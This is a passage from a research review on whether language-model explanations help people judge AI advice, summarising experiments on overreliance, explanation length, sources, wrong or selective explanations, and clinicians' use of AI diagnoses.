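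If these explanations describe how a model works, they should help people predict what it will do next. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, with and without its explanations. The explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

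### Longer answers raised confidence

Steyvers and colleagues also ran the main experiment on length. Each of their 301 participants saw a language model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some groups saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, an older Google model, and others trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

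To measure how well people told right answers from wrong ones, the researchers used the AUC (area under the curve). Take one right answer and one wrong answer at random. The AUC is the chance that the person was more confident in the right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If people could only accept or reject each answer, the AUC would be tied directly to discrimination:

AUC = (1 + a − b) / 2.

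An AUC of 0.54 would then correspond to a discrimination of 8 points, and 0.75 to 50 points.

| Who judged the answers, and from what | AUC |
|---|---|
| The model, from its internal confidence | 0.75–0.78 |
| People, from the model's ordinary explanations | 0.59–0.60 |
| People, from long explanations in a set tone | 0.54 |
| People, from the answer and a set tone only | 0.57 |

The models' internal probabilities therefore contained much more information about their mistakes than people could get from the text. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Developers train language models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed answers. After a model has written an answer, it may also continue with whatever text best fits that answer, which would make the explanation sound more certain than the model's probabilities justify.

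The last two rows of the table come from the length experiment, in which 179 people saw nine versions of the explanations, combining three tones ("I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am not sure") with three lengths. With GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest, with a median of 9 words, gave only the answer and the tone.

People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and least confident in answers with no reasons. The data were about 25 times more likely if the length of an explanation affected confidence than if it did not. They were over 100 times more likely if giving a short explanation rather than none affected confidence than if it did not.

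The evidence that the extra words didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones comes from comparing the two extremes, long explanations (0.54) and bare answers (0.57). The data were about four times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one. But both figures are probably lower than they would be in ordinary use. The researchers assigned the tones without regard to whether the answer was right, so "I am sure" appeared on wrong answers as often as on right ones. People who relied on the tone would have judged the answers less accurately at every length.

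People were significantly better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the explanation's tone matched the model's confidence. The researchers simulated this by keeping only the cases in which the two happened to match, such as an unsure explanation for an answer the model was unsure about. However, people's own final answers to the exam questions were no more accurate, because few of them knew the subjects well enough to find a better answer. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Zhang's experiment with confidence scores had a similar result.

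### An explanation against none

Most of the later experiments compare an explanation with no explanation and don't vary length alone. Kim and colleagues limited every explanation to one paragraph of at most 180 words. They recruited 308 people online to answer factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each person saw eight responses from a fictional assistant called Theta, half of them wrong. Each response came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

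| | Neither | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with correct advice | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Overreliance | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Discrimination (calculated) | −11.0 points | −4.6 points | 5.2 points | 3.0 points |
| Team accuracy, AI right half the time | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| Team accuracy if the AI were right 90% of the time | 62.7% | 72.1% | 69.2% | 74.2% |

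Without sources, explanations raised people's accuracy from 67.2% to 78.2% when Theta was right and lowered it from 21.8% to 17.2% when Theta was wrong. People therefore agreed more with both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but not significantly, and the simplest interpretation is that explanations made people defer to Theta more. Discrimination is negative in two columns because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so Theta's wrong answers were often the ones people would have guessed anyway.

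When answers came with explanations, people rated right and wrong ones as about equally well justified. On a seven-point scale, an explanation raised the average rating from 2.58 to 5.52 for right answers and from 2.81 to 5.51 for wrong ones. Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, 65% of people wrote a follow-up question if there was no explanation, compared with 28% if there was one.

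Fluent text might persuade people through its style more than its reasons. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues tested this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (May 2026) by varying the style of explanations while keeping their average length similar. Their 320 participants predicted either people's incomes or whether students would pass a course, with help from GPT-4o, whose predictions were right roughly 70% of the time. One group saw only GPT-4o's predictions, and the others also saw neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanations. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned the true answer after each one.

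The explanations did not significantly change accuracy (p = 0.44). They did affect how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03), but a more persuasive style did not increase the effect. Only the neutral explanation led to significantly more agreement than the prediction alone, and the extremely persuasive text seems to have had less influence than the milder versions. The researchers had expected more persuasive explanations to increase reliance and reduce accuracy.

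Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra agreement came from cases in which the AI was wrong. This would explain why accuracy didn't improve, but they looked for the pattern only after seeing the main results. The lack of improvement is weak evidence on its own. If an AI is right 70% of the time, five points more agreement with all its advice would raise accuracy by only two points, which would be easy to miss in a study with 80 people per explanation type.

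Besides the groups shown the plainest and fullest displays, the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues had two groups that separated the effect of a written explanation from the effect of splitting the advice by data source. Adding a written explanation to the plain verdict raised both agreement with correct advice and overreliance by about four points, so discrimination stayed at about 12 points. Adding separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications, without explanations, raised agreement with correct advice by about four points and overreliance by about seven, so discrimination fell to 8.5 points.

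Averaged over both advice displays, explanations raised the odds of a right decision by about 16% (p = 0.025), because people accepted more of the correct advice. They rejected wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be chance. Split advice made people significantly less likely to reject wrong advice. This drop came from cases in which the two verdicts agreed, where the rejection rate fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. Participants may have treated the verdicts as independent confirmation, although both came from GPT-5.1 and could share the same mistake.

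The fullest display in this experiment was also the longest, with three explanations instead of one. Its effect could therefore have come from its length, the separate verdicts, the additional reasons or some combination of these.

### Contradictions, sources and evidence

A language model's explanation can expose a mistake by contradicting the answer. Theta's answer to the question about Brazil, that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, was wrong. Its explanation listed populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, so anyone who compared the numbers could see that the share was about half.

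Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment contained such a contradiction. People still followed these answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, so the three questions themselves may account for part of the difference.

With this kind of error, shortening the explanation can also remove a sign that the answer is wrong. A one-sentence version might have mentioned only that Brazil is the continent's largest country by area and population. That statement is true but supports the wrong answer, and the reader would have no other statement to compare it with.

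Sources had a more promising effect than explanations. When Theta gave no explanation, sources increased agreement with its right answers by six points and reduced agreement with its wrong ones by ten. Participants clicked on a source in only about a quarter of the cases that offered one, and 189 of the 308 never clicked. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this gap may exist because more careful people were more likely to click. The links were also real and mostly accurate, which a chatbot's links often are not.

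Showing sources alone led to the least overreliance, but people agreed with correct advice more often when they also saw an explanation. By the accuracy formula, showing both leads to more accurate decisions than showing sources alone only if the AI is right more than about 57% of the time.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made the evidence easier to reach in *Show me the evidence*, which was posted in January and is also included in Sun's thesis. They asked 208 people to evaluate an AI fact-checker's verdicts on eight claims. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Two documents on which the AI had based each verdict were one click away on the same screen. For each claim, participants either used the AI's verdict or chose to do more research.

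All participants saw a sentence giving the AI's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. A control group saw no explanation. A second group saw an explanation of why the AI had reached its verdict, and a third saw an explanation of why it was more or less certain, which pointed out agreements and conflicts in the evidence. The researchers edited the two kinds of explanation to similar lengths.

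| | Verdict and certainty only | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used correct verdicts | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used wrong verdicts (overreliance) | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Discrimination (calculated) | 37.3 points | 36.6 points | 39.3 points |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

Warren and colleagues had expected explanations of uncertainty to reduce overreliance. The results were in that direction, but none of the differences in use of the AI's verdicts was significant. With about 70 people per group and four wrong verdicts each, the study could have missed a difference of a few points. The explanations of uncertainty were also hard to follow, and some participants found them confusing. One, about whether a windmill ever generates as much energy as was used to build it, listed the match between "expended to" and "invested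 in building" as a reason for lower certainty.

The clearest effect was that people with either kind of explanation were less likely to open all the evidence. Their decisions were still about as good as those of people who had read more of it. The explanations may have served as adequate summaries, with the documents available whenever something looked wrong. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations don't necessarily increase overreliance when people have access to evidence. But their experiment can't show that this access prevented overreliance, because every group had the documents.

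### Explanations that helped with logic but not with puzzles

The strongest result in favour of language-model explanations comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They ran three experiments with science and engineering students, who earned money for each right answer. Two used visual puzzles in which students chose which of eight pictures completed a pattern. The other used LSAT logic questions, like those in Bansal's experiment.

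In the first puzzle experiment, 27 students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and then an explanation, and could change their answer after each. The explanation was either text written by a language model or a heatmap showing the parts of the picture that most influenced another AI.

| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
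| Confidence (1–5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The answer improved students' accuracy but not their confidence. The explanation raised only their confidence. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with language models standing in for human readers. The models' stated confidence rose when text was present, regardless of its content.

The second puzzle experiment had 100 students in five groups of 20, and the AI was right on six of ten puzzles. The group without AI help got 24.6% right. The four groups with AI help got 53.5% to 60.5% right and did not differ significantly from each other.

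Cohen and colleagues also measured error recovery, the share of cases with wrong advice in which a person found the right answer. This is (1 − b)·r in the formula for tasks with more than two answers. Recovery was 16.2% with language-model explanations and 37.5% when students saw the AI's probability for each possible answer, but the differences between the groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

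The LSAT experiment had 80 students, again with 20 in each group and an AI, ChatGPT-5, that was right on six of ten questions. One group saw explanations from Bansal's experiment instead of ChatGPT-5's own.

| | Answer alone | Answer and probabilities | Expert-written explanation | Language-model explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with correct advice | 62.5% | 55.0% | 68.3% | 89.2% |
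| Error recovery | 27.5% | 35.0% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Team accuracy | 48.5% | 47.0% | 55.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw language-model explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group, and were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. They accepted more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, so they were not just deferring to it. They scored 24 percentage points higher than students shown only the AI's answer, with about 16 of those points coming from accepting right answers and the other 8 from correcting wrong ones. If they behaved the same way with a better AI, they would remain more accurate than it until its accuracy reached about 81%.

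The gain in accuracy is large for such small groups, but the gain in error recovery is less certain. Recovery was measured on four wrong answers that every student saw, so each group's recovery rate comes from 80 decisions. The paper also reports the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which suggests a copying error in one of them. A rough test that treats the decisions as independent gives p ≈ 0.07 for the differences in recovery among the four groups.

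Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations helped here and not with the puzzles because words suit a verbal argument better than a visual pattern, where the reader has to translate them back into shapes. The explanations also came from different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote the puzzle explanations, had solved only 10 of 16 puzzles and sometimes needed help counting the shapes. ChatGPT-5, which wrote the explanations here, was a newer model working on text. Since the task, the model and the explanations changed together, the experiments can't show which mattered.

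Bansal's participants gained nothing from explanations on LSAT questions, but a researcher had written those explanations to sound equally convincing for right and wrong answers. An argument for a wrong answer to a logic question must contain a faulty step or assumption. If ChatGPT-5's arguments made that fault easier to see, they would have made the answers easier to check. The students' English may also have mattered, because a clear explanation can help someone understand the question. The researchers required a sufficient level of English but did not test it.

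The LSAT result doesn't favour short explanations, since the expert-written ones were at most two sentences long and improved accuracy much less than ChatGPT-5's. But the two sets also differed in authorship and wording, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length either. A direct test would have ChatGPT-5 explain the same answers in two sentences for one group and in full for another, and compare how many of its errors each group corrected.

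## 2023–2026: Studies with clinicians and other trained evaluators

Most participants in the experiments so far were lay people. People with training might use explanations better because they can check a stated reason against what they already know. But a specialist may find nothing new in an explanation, and a busy one may treat it as a reason not to look further.

### Hospital clinicians and a biased AI

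In 2023 the medical journal JAMA published an early large test by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. Doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist reported that 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. The explanations highlighted parts of an image. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the predictions to be systematically wrong.

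Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) summarizes the paper's main results. Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 points over their unaided level when they saw ordinary predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when they saw biased predictions, and explanations did not prevent the drop. The 4.4-point gain includes the benefit of the predictions themselves, so it doesn't show how much the explanations added.

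Highlights may be a poor way to expose bias. If an AI predicts pneumonia too readily in elderly patients, for example, a coloured patch on the lung doesn't show that the patient's age affected the answer. The patch marks a plausible place to look for pneumonia, so the clinician has no reason to suspect bias.

### Medical students and 3,855 diagnoses

Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, tested written reasons on 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth year at a Chinese teaching hospital. In each of 15 cases, students divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, saw advice from GPT-4o, and could then revise their answer. More accurate answers earned them more money and increased a donation to patients. The AI was right in about 73% of cases.

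About half the students saw only the AI's advice. The others also saw a reason for it, such as the patient's pain in the lower right abdomen, high white blood cell count and tenderness at a point associated with appendicitis. The experiment measured accuracy as the probability a student assigned to the right diagnosis, so a student who was 60% sure of it scored 60%.

According to the paper's abstract, explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the AI was wrong. The detailed results show larger effects.

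| Probability placed on the right diagnosis | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 87.4% | 14.3% |
| Advice with a reason | 93.7% | 9.4% |
| Change | +6.3 points | −4.9 points |

The paper also reports an average gain of slightly over 3 points across all cases. That fits the table, but the abstract's figures imply a gain of only 1.9 points, so the table is probably more reliable.

Most of this looks like deference. Khanna and colleagues calculated how accurate students must have assumed the AI to be from how far they revised their probabilities. Without reasons, students treated its advice as 84% accurate when it was right and 76% accurate when it was wrong. With reasons, the figures were 88% and 79%. The two increases were similar, and all four figures were above the AI's true accuracy.

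The wrong advice did more damage than the reasons given for it. When the AI was wrong, students who started with the right diagnosis placed about 80% on it before seeing the advice. That fell to 36% after they saw the advice alone and 21% after they saw it with a reason. But reasons helped students who started with the wrong diagnosis and received correct advice. They ended up placing 88% on the right diagnosis, compared with 75% for those who saw the advice alone.

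The experiment also varied whether the AI named one diagnosis or gave probabilities for several. When the advice was wrong and students saw no reasons, they chose the right diagnosis 18.2% of the time with probabilities and 10.4% with a single diagnosis. With reasons, these figures fell to 11.6% and 7.3%, and much of the benefit of showing probabilities disappeared. Neither drop was significant at the 5% level, and the comparisons use only about 500 decisions per format.

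### When explaining pays on average

If an explanation adds g points of accuracy when the AI is right and costs l points when it is wrong, its average effect with an AI of accuracy p is

p·g − (1 − p)·l,

which is zero when p = l / (g + l). With the abstract's figures, explaining breaks even at 4.6 / 8.9, or an AI accuracy of about 52%. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the average gain would be 0.8 × 4.3 − 0.2 × 4.6, or about 2.5 points. The figures in the table put the break-even point at about 44% and the gain at 80% accuracy at about 4.1 points. Both calculations assume that people would respond to another AI in the same way.

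An average gain in accuracy can still be unacceptable if some errors do more harm than others. If an AI is right about 800 of 1,000 patients, and each point of accuracy is one correct diagnosis per hundred patients, the abstract's figures imply that explanations would add about 34 correct diagnoses among the 800 and lose about 9 among the other 200. If the 34 patients have rashes that would have cleared up anyway and the 9 have heart attacks that look like indigestion, the explanations do more harm than good. In general, this happens once a lost diagnosis does, on average, more than about 3.7 times as much harm as a gained one prevents.

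The gains and losses also fall on different people. With a biased AI like the one in the JAMA experiment, the same group of patients could bear the losses repeatedly.

Khanna and colleagues propose showing the AI's reasons only when its confidence is above a set threshold. They calculate that this would be worth 25–40% more than always showing them. The threshold would not protect patients when the AI is confident but wrong.

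### Screening ideas for an innovation challenge

The consequences of errors also matter in an experiment with MIT Solve, which runs challenges for social-impact projects. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 evaluators make 3,002 decisions about which of 48 proposals should go forward. Some evaluators had no AI, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject, and some saw the same recommendation with a written rationale.

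*The Narrative AI Advantage* (2024), an earlier paper on the experiment, reports 72 experts and 156 community screeners, though press reports describe all 228 as experienced evaluators. The Harvard Business School AI Institute calls the screeners non-experts, so the results come mostly from people without expert knowledge of the subject, although they were judging real submissions.

Evaluators followed the AI more often when it gave rationales, but their decisions were no better than with the recommendation alone. The researchers' accounts differ on whether people given rationales still did better than people with no AI. In the 2025 paper, both AI groups did better than the group with no AI. According to *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), the recommendation improved decisions in the 2026 version only when it came without a rationale.

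Rationales increased compliance with advice to reject more than with advice to accept. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that evaluators therefore rejected substantially more proposals that an expert panel thought should advance. This is often the worse mistake in early screening. A weak proposal that advances takes someone time to read again, but a good one that is rejected may never get another chance, and nobody learns what it would have achieved.

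According to *Innovating with Generative AI*, people who saw rationales engaged less with the proposals and overruled the AI less often, even when overruling it would have improved the decision. The effect was strongest for borderline proposals. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, people with explanations also opened less of the evidence, but they decided about as well as people without them. A one-sided argument for rejecting an idea may be a worse substitute for reading the proposal than those explanations were for reading the evidence.

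"Correct" in this experiment means agreeing with the expert panel, and nobody knows which proposals would have succeeded. If the panel was too cautious about unusual ideas, the experiment could understate how many promising ones the evaluators missed.

### How consistent are the results with clinicians?

Two reviews published in 2026 give different impressions of the clinical evidence. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) included 45 studies with at least 30 health professionals each. Of the 13 that tested whether explanations changed performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm.

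Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) seem more positive in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*. They found 53 studies of explanations or displays of uncertainty. Of these, 38 reported benefits and 22 reported problems such as overreliance or extra mental effort, so at least seven reported both. But they counted easier interpretation as a benefit, along with better diagnoses, and included confidence scores. The count by Jackson and colleagues is more relevant to whether giving reasons improves decisions.

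A study can also find a benefit because of the cases it uses. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, all the diagnostic advice was correct, so even blind trust would have improved accuracy. The result shows that explanations can help clinicians accept good advice they would otherwise reject, but it doesn't show how clinicians would handle incorrect advice.

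*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction. Most of the improvement came from the prediction, and the further gain from the explanation was not statistically significant. Alufaisan and colleagues had found the same pattern with lay people predicting incomes.

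Differences in how often the AI was wrong probably explain some of the disagreement. Only 13 of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed reported results separately for right and wrong advice. Three found that explanations made clinicians more likely to be misled by the AI's mistakes, while two found that explanations made them more likely to accept correct advice. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, where clinicians have many other demands on their attention.

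### Does expertise protect people?

The most direct comparison of lay people and doctors is a study of skin lesions by Xu and colleagues, published in Nature Medicine in August 2026. Participants saw the AI's prediction alone, with a language model's explanation, or with example images of similar conditions. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that lay people deferred to the AI most when they saw the language model's explanations. With these explanations, their accuracy rose by 13.4% when the AI was right, more than with the other displays, and fell by 21.1% when the AI was wrong, compared with 14.6% when they saw only the prediction.

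Primary care physicians resisted wrong advice better, but adding explanations to the AI's predictions didn't make them more accurate. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with the prediction and an explanation, and by 25.8% with the prediction alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. The explanations did make their confidence a better indicator of whether they were right, which could be valuable if it leads doctors to refer doubtful cases to a dermatologist.

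Other evidence on experience is less consistent. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which experts followed wrong advice less often than non-experts. They also describe a study in which explanations helped experts, but not non-experts, when the AI was unsure.

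For AI assistance in general, with or without explanations, Jackson and colleagues found nine studies in which experts and non-experts benefited about equally, six in which non-experts benefited more, and two in which experts benefited more. The studies define experts differently, ranging from residents compared with students to subspecialists compared with general doctors.

Khanna and colleagues seem to contradict the idea that skill protects people. They ranked students by how accurate their answers were before they received any advice.

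| Change with reasons | Least accurate quarter | Most accurate quarter |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | +5.2 points | +4.2 points |
| AI wrong | −2.6 points (9.2% to 6.6%) | −10.0 points (25.5% to 15.5%) |
| AI accuracy at which reasons break even (calculated) | 33% | 70% |

When the AI was wrong, the best students lost the most accuracy from reading its reasons, because they would otherwise have been the most accurate. Their skill still gave them some protection. Even after reading a reason for the wrong diagnosis, they placed more than twice as much probability on the right one as the weakest students did. With an AI that is right 73% of the time, the reasons gave the best students almost no benefit on average.

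### Length and format in radiology

Almost none of this research tests how long or how focused an explanation should be.

| Study | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Whether there was an explanation |
| Khanna and colleagues | Whether there was an explanation, and whether the advice gave probabilities |
| Lane and colleagues | Whether there was an explanation |
| Neurosurgeons reading brain scans | Whether there was an explanation |
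| Xu and colleagues | Whether there was an explanation, and its type |

*Fool Me Once* (2024) also compared types of explanation. Eighty-five doctors and medical students read chest X-rays with one of three kinds of explanation or none.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of an explanation's length. In this experiment, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan, writing the diagnosis in their own words. One group had no AI. The second saw a brief answer from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, the third saw a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, and the fourth saw step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis.

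| | Brief answer | Five diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 63 words | 209 words | 189 words |
| Accuracy of GPT-4's first or only diagnosis | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Followed a correct diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis (overreliance) | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

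The last two rows show ranges because the results depended on whether the explanation was correct. Only step-by-step reasoning produced a statistically significant improvement over no AI, and this improvement was significantly larger than with either of the other formats.

The two long formats had very different effects, so length can't have been the main factor. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth. The list also divides its text among five possibilities, whereas step-by-step reasoning gives one argument that a radiologist can check against the scan.

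Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists notice the model's mistakes. That fits the comparison with the list, but radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw the brief answer. The reasoning group accepted somewhat more correct advice, but it also received more of it, because GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases instead of 15.

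The researchers tried to remove this advantage in two ways. In a regression that controlled for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning still did better than the other two formats. They also analyzed only the cases in which the diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. In those cases, the radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the brief answer, and step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. Across all cases, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists.

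## 2024–2026: When the explanation is wrong or chosen to steer

Most experiments on explained advice vary whether the AI's answer is correct, with little regard for whether its explanation is. An AI can give the right answer with a bad reason, and a rule for choosing which reasons to show can choose the wrong ones. Focused explanations are especially prone to the second problem because someone or something has to decide what to leave out.

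### Three different failures

Suppose the AI advises a loan officer to refuse an applicant. Its explanation could let her down in three ways.

| Failure | What the officer sees | Her likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice with a plausible explanation | Two true and sensible reasons for refusing someone who would have repaid | She refuses (overreliance) |
| Right advice with a wrong explanation | A missed payment that never happened, as the reason for refusing someone who would have defaulted | She spots the error and approves (underreliance) |
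| A selection without the deciding fact | The two largest factors, both true, but not the savings, which the bank recorded as €3,500 instead of €35,000 | She refuses, because nothing prompts her to check the savings |

Most research on overreliance concerns wrong advice with a plausible explanation. For example, the reasons given for wrong diagnoses misled medical students. Leaving out the savings also leads her to accept wrong advice, but in this case the full table would have contained the clue that the advice was wrong.

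An explanation can give a true reason and still be unfaithful, if the model never used that reason. A selective explanation can faithfully report part of what the model used but leave out something important. Researchers who show people "wrong" explanations usually test whether the explanation fits the facts of the case or the advice it accompanies, rather than whether it is faithful or omits something important.

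### What people learn from a wrong explanation

In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants classified six photographs alone, then twelve under one of four conditions, with 40 people in each, then another six alone. GPT-4o supplied the advice, which was always right, and explanations of up to three sentences. Some explanations were wrong because they attributed features visible in the photograph to the wrong style.

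| | No AI | Advice only | Right explanation | Wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the twelve buildings | 60.8% | 87.9% | 92.5% | 86.0% |
| Accuracy afterwards, alone | 51.3% | 65.4% | 72.5% | 63.3% |
| Change from the first test to the last | −2.9 points | +13.8 points | +13.7 points | +11.2 points |
| Score for describing the styles (out of 100) | 57.2 | 62.4 | 60.0 | 54.6 |

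While people had the AI's help, they were significantly less accurate with wrong explanations than with right ones. All the advice was right, so their errors were underreliance, at 14.0% with wrong explanations and 7.5% with right ones. Accuracy with wrong explanations was not significantly lower than with advice alone.

The evidence on what people knew afterwards is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The nine-point gap on the last test between people who saw wrong explanations and the others was not significant (p = 0.085), and about seven of those points were already there on the first test, before anyone had seen an explanation. People who saw wrong explanations improved almost as much as the others.

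Participants' descriptions of the three styles give more reason for concern. People who had seen wrong explanations scored significantly lower than those who had seen only the advice (p = 0.046), though not significantly lower than those who had seen correct explanations or had no AI. They may have learned to recognise the buildings while picking up false ideas about what distinguishes the styles. The session took about 15 minutes, so the experiment can't show how long such ideas last.

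### Rejecting good advice because of a bad reason

A wrong explanation can also discourage people from following good advice. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) lists this among the risks of explanations. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations considered harmful*, call it a halo effect, because people who think poorly of the explanation come to think poorly of the advice too.

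Twenty-two master's students in AI worked on 19 logic puzzles with a simulated version of ChatGPT. It answered 13 puzzles correctly but gave misleading explanations for six of those. One puzzle asked which word did not belong with the others. The AI correctly picked "flowers" but explained that the other words were colours. The intended reason was that they were all names of flowers.

Students were significantly less accurate when correct answers came with misleading explanations than when they came with good ones (p < 0.001). A randomly chosen student's accuracy on the puzzles with good explanations would be higher than a randomly chosen student's accuracy on those with misleading explanations about 79% of the time. The gap was largest among the least accurate students. But every student saw the same puzzles with the same explanations, so the six puzzles with misleading explanations may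 just have been harder.

Students' confidence did not fall significantly (p = 0.086), which Cabitza and colleagues take as a sign that they didn't notice anything wrong. This interpretation is hard to reconcile with the halo effect, since people who reject advice because of a bad explanation must have noticed something. Perhaps some did notice and were just as confident in their own wrong answers. With 22 students, the test could also have missed a real fall in confidence.

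*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from a small test in which eight clinicians chose insulin doses with AI advice. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the explanations without telling the clinicians, so that factors appeared with the wrong effects. The benefit of the AI's help shrank and in some cases reversed, most of all for junior doctors. But the measure of benefit combined dose accuracy with the clinician's confidence, so it doesn't show how much the doses themselves got worse.

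### When a mismatched explanation is a useful warning

To separate the effects of wrong advice and wrong explanations, an experiment has to pair both correct and incorrect advice with both correct and incorrect explanations. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, did this with 136 people, most of whom had some experience of birdwatching. Each person identified the species in twelve photographs, first alone and then with an AI that was right half the time. The AI's explanation was either a sentence about the bird's features or the three most similar photographs in its training data.

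An explanation counted as correct if it fitted the species the AI had named, even if the AI had named the wrong one, so a correct explanation could support wrong advice. Each person saw three photographs for each of the four combinations of right or wrong advice and correct or incorrect explanation.

Correct explanations made people more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was right, but less likely to keep their own right answer when the AI was wrong. The explanations had no significant effect on the accuracy of final answers. People seem to have deferred to the AI, trusting it more when its explanation agreed with its answer.

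The clearest example comes from the 42 experts who saw photographs as explanations. When they had first chosen the right species and the AI then gave a wrong one, they kept their answer 57% of the time if the explanation was incorrect, but only 29% if it was correct. Three photographs of one species look like strong evidence, while three that don't match the AI's answer give an expert a reason to doubt it. In one case, the AI called a Tennessee warbler an orange-crowned warbler, but all three of its example photographs showed Tennessee warblers. This pattern did not appear with explanations in words.

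A mismatch did more harm to non-experts. With photographs as explanations, their final accuracy was 49.3% when the explanations were correct and 36.7% when they were not. The AI's own accuracy was 50%. Non-experts rejected more of its good advice and knew too little to replace it with something better.

The researchers made mismatches between the AI's explanation and its answer equally common with right and wrong advice, so participants could not use them to judge whether the advice was right. In a working system, mismatches might be informative. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 cases, and its explanation fails to match its answer on 8 of those 80 and on 8 of the other 20. Advice with a mismatch then has only a 50% chance of being right, so the person should look again. A selection rule that keeps only the reasons supporting the AI's answer would remove this warning.

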